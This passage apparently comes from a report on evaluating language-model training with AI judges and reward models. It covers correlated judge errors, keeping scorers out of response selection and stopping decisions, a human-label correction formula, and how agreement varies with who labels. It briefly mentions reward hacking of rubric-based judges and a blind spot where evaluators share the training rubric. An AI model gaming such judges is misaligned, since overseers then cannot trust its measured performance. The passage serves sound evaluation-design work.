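Using several scorers is the easiest precaution, but it helps less than one might expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language-model judges were so correlated that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Scalar reward models often share public preference data, so a panel of them may have the same problem. Pairing a scalar model with a generative judge from a different developer is better, particularly if human labels show that the two fail on different kinds of responses.

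The scorers should also play no part in producing or selecting the responses they score. For example, one model can choose the best of four responses from each policy, and a different model can compare the chosen responses. Researchers can also compare one randomly chosen response from each policy, which shows what a user would normally get. They should not use the scorers to decide when to stop training either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only for evaluation. But the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, so it can detect when the judge misapplies a criterion but not when the rubric omits something important.

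Fresh human labels can correct a scorer as well as test it. A method described by Fiedler combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one:

corrected result = human result on the sample + λ × (scorer's result on the large set − scorer's result on the sample).

The number λ controls how much weight the scorer gets. Suppose a scorer compares two policies' responses to 5,000 prompts and picks the policy trained under the new rubric 42% of the time. On another 300 prompts, people pick that policy 47% of the time and the scorer picks it 44% of the time. With λ = 1, the corrected win rate is 47 + (42 − 44) = 45%. The human labels have to cover responses from the policies being compared, and labelers could use human-written rubrics like RubricBench's.

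The result also depends on who does the labelling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. A rubric edit could therefore bring a judge's scores closer to one group's ratings without bringing them closer to the other's.
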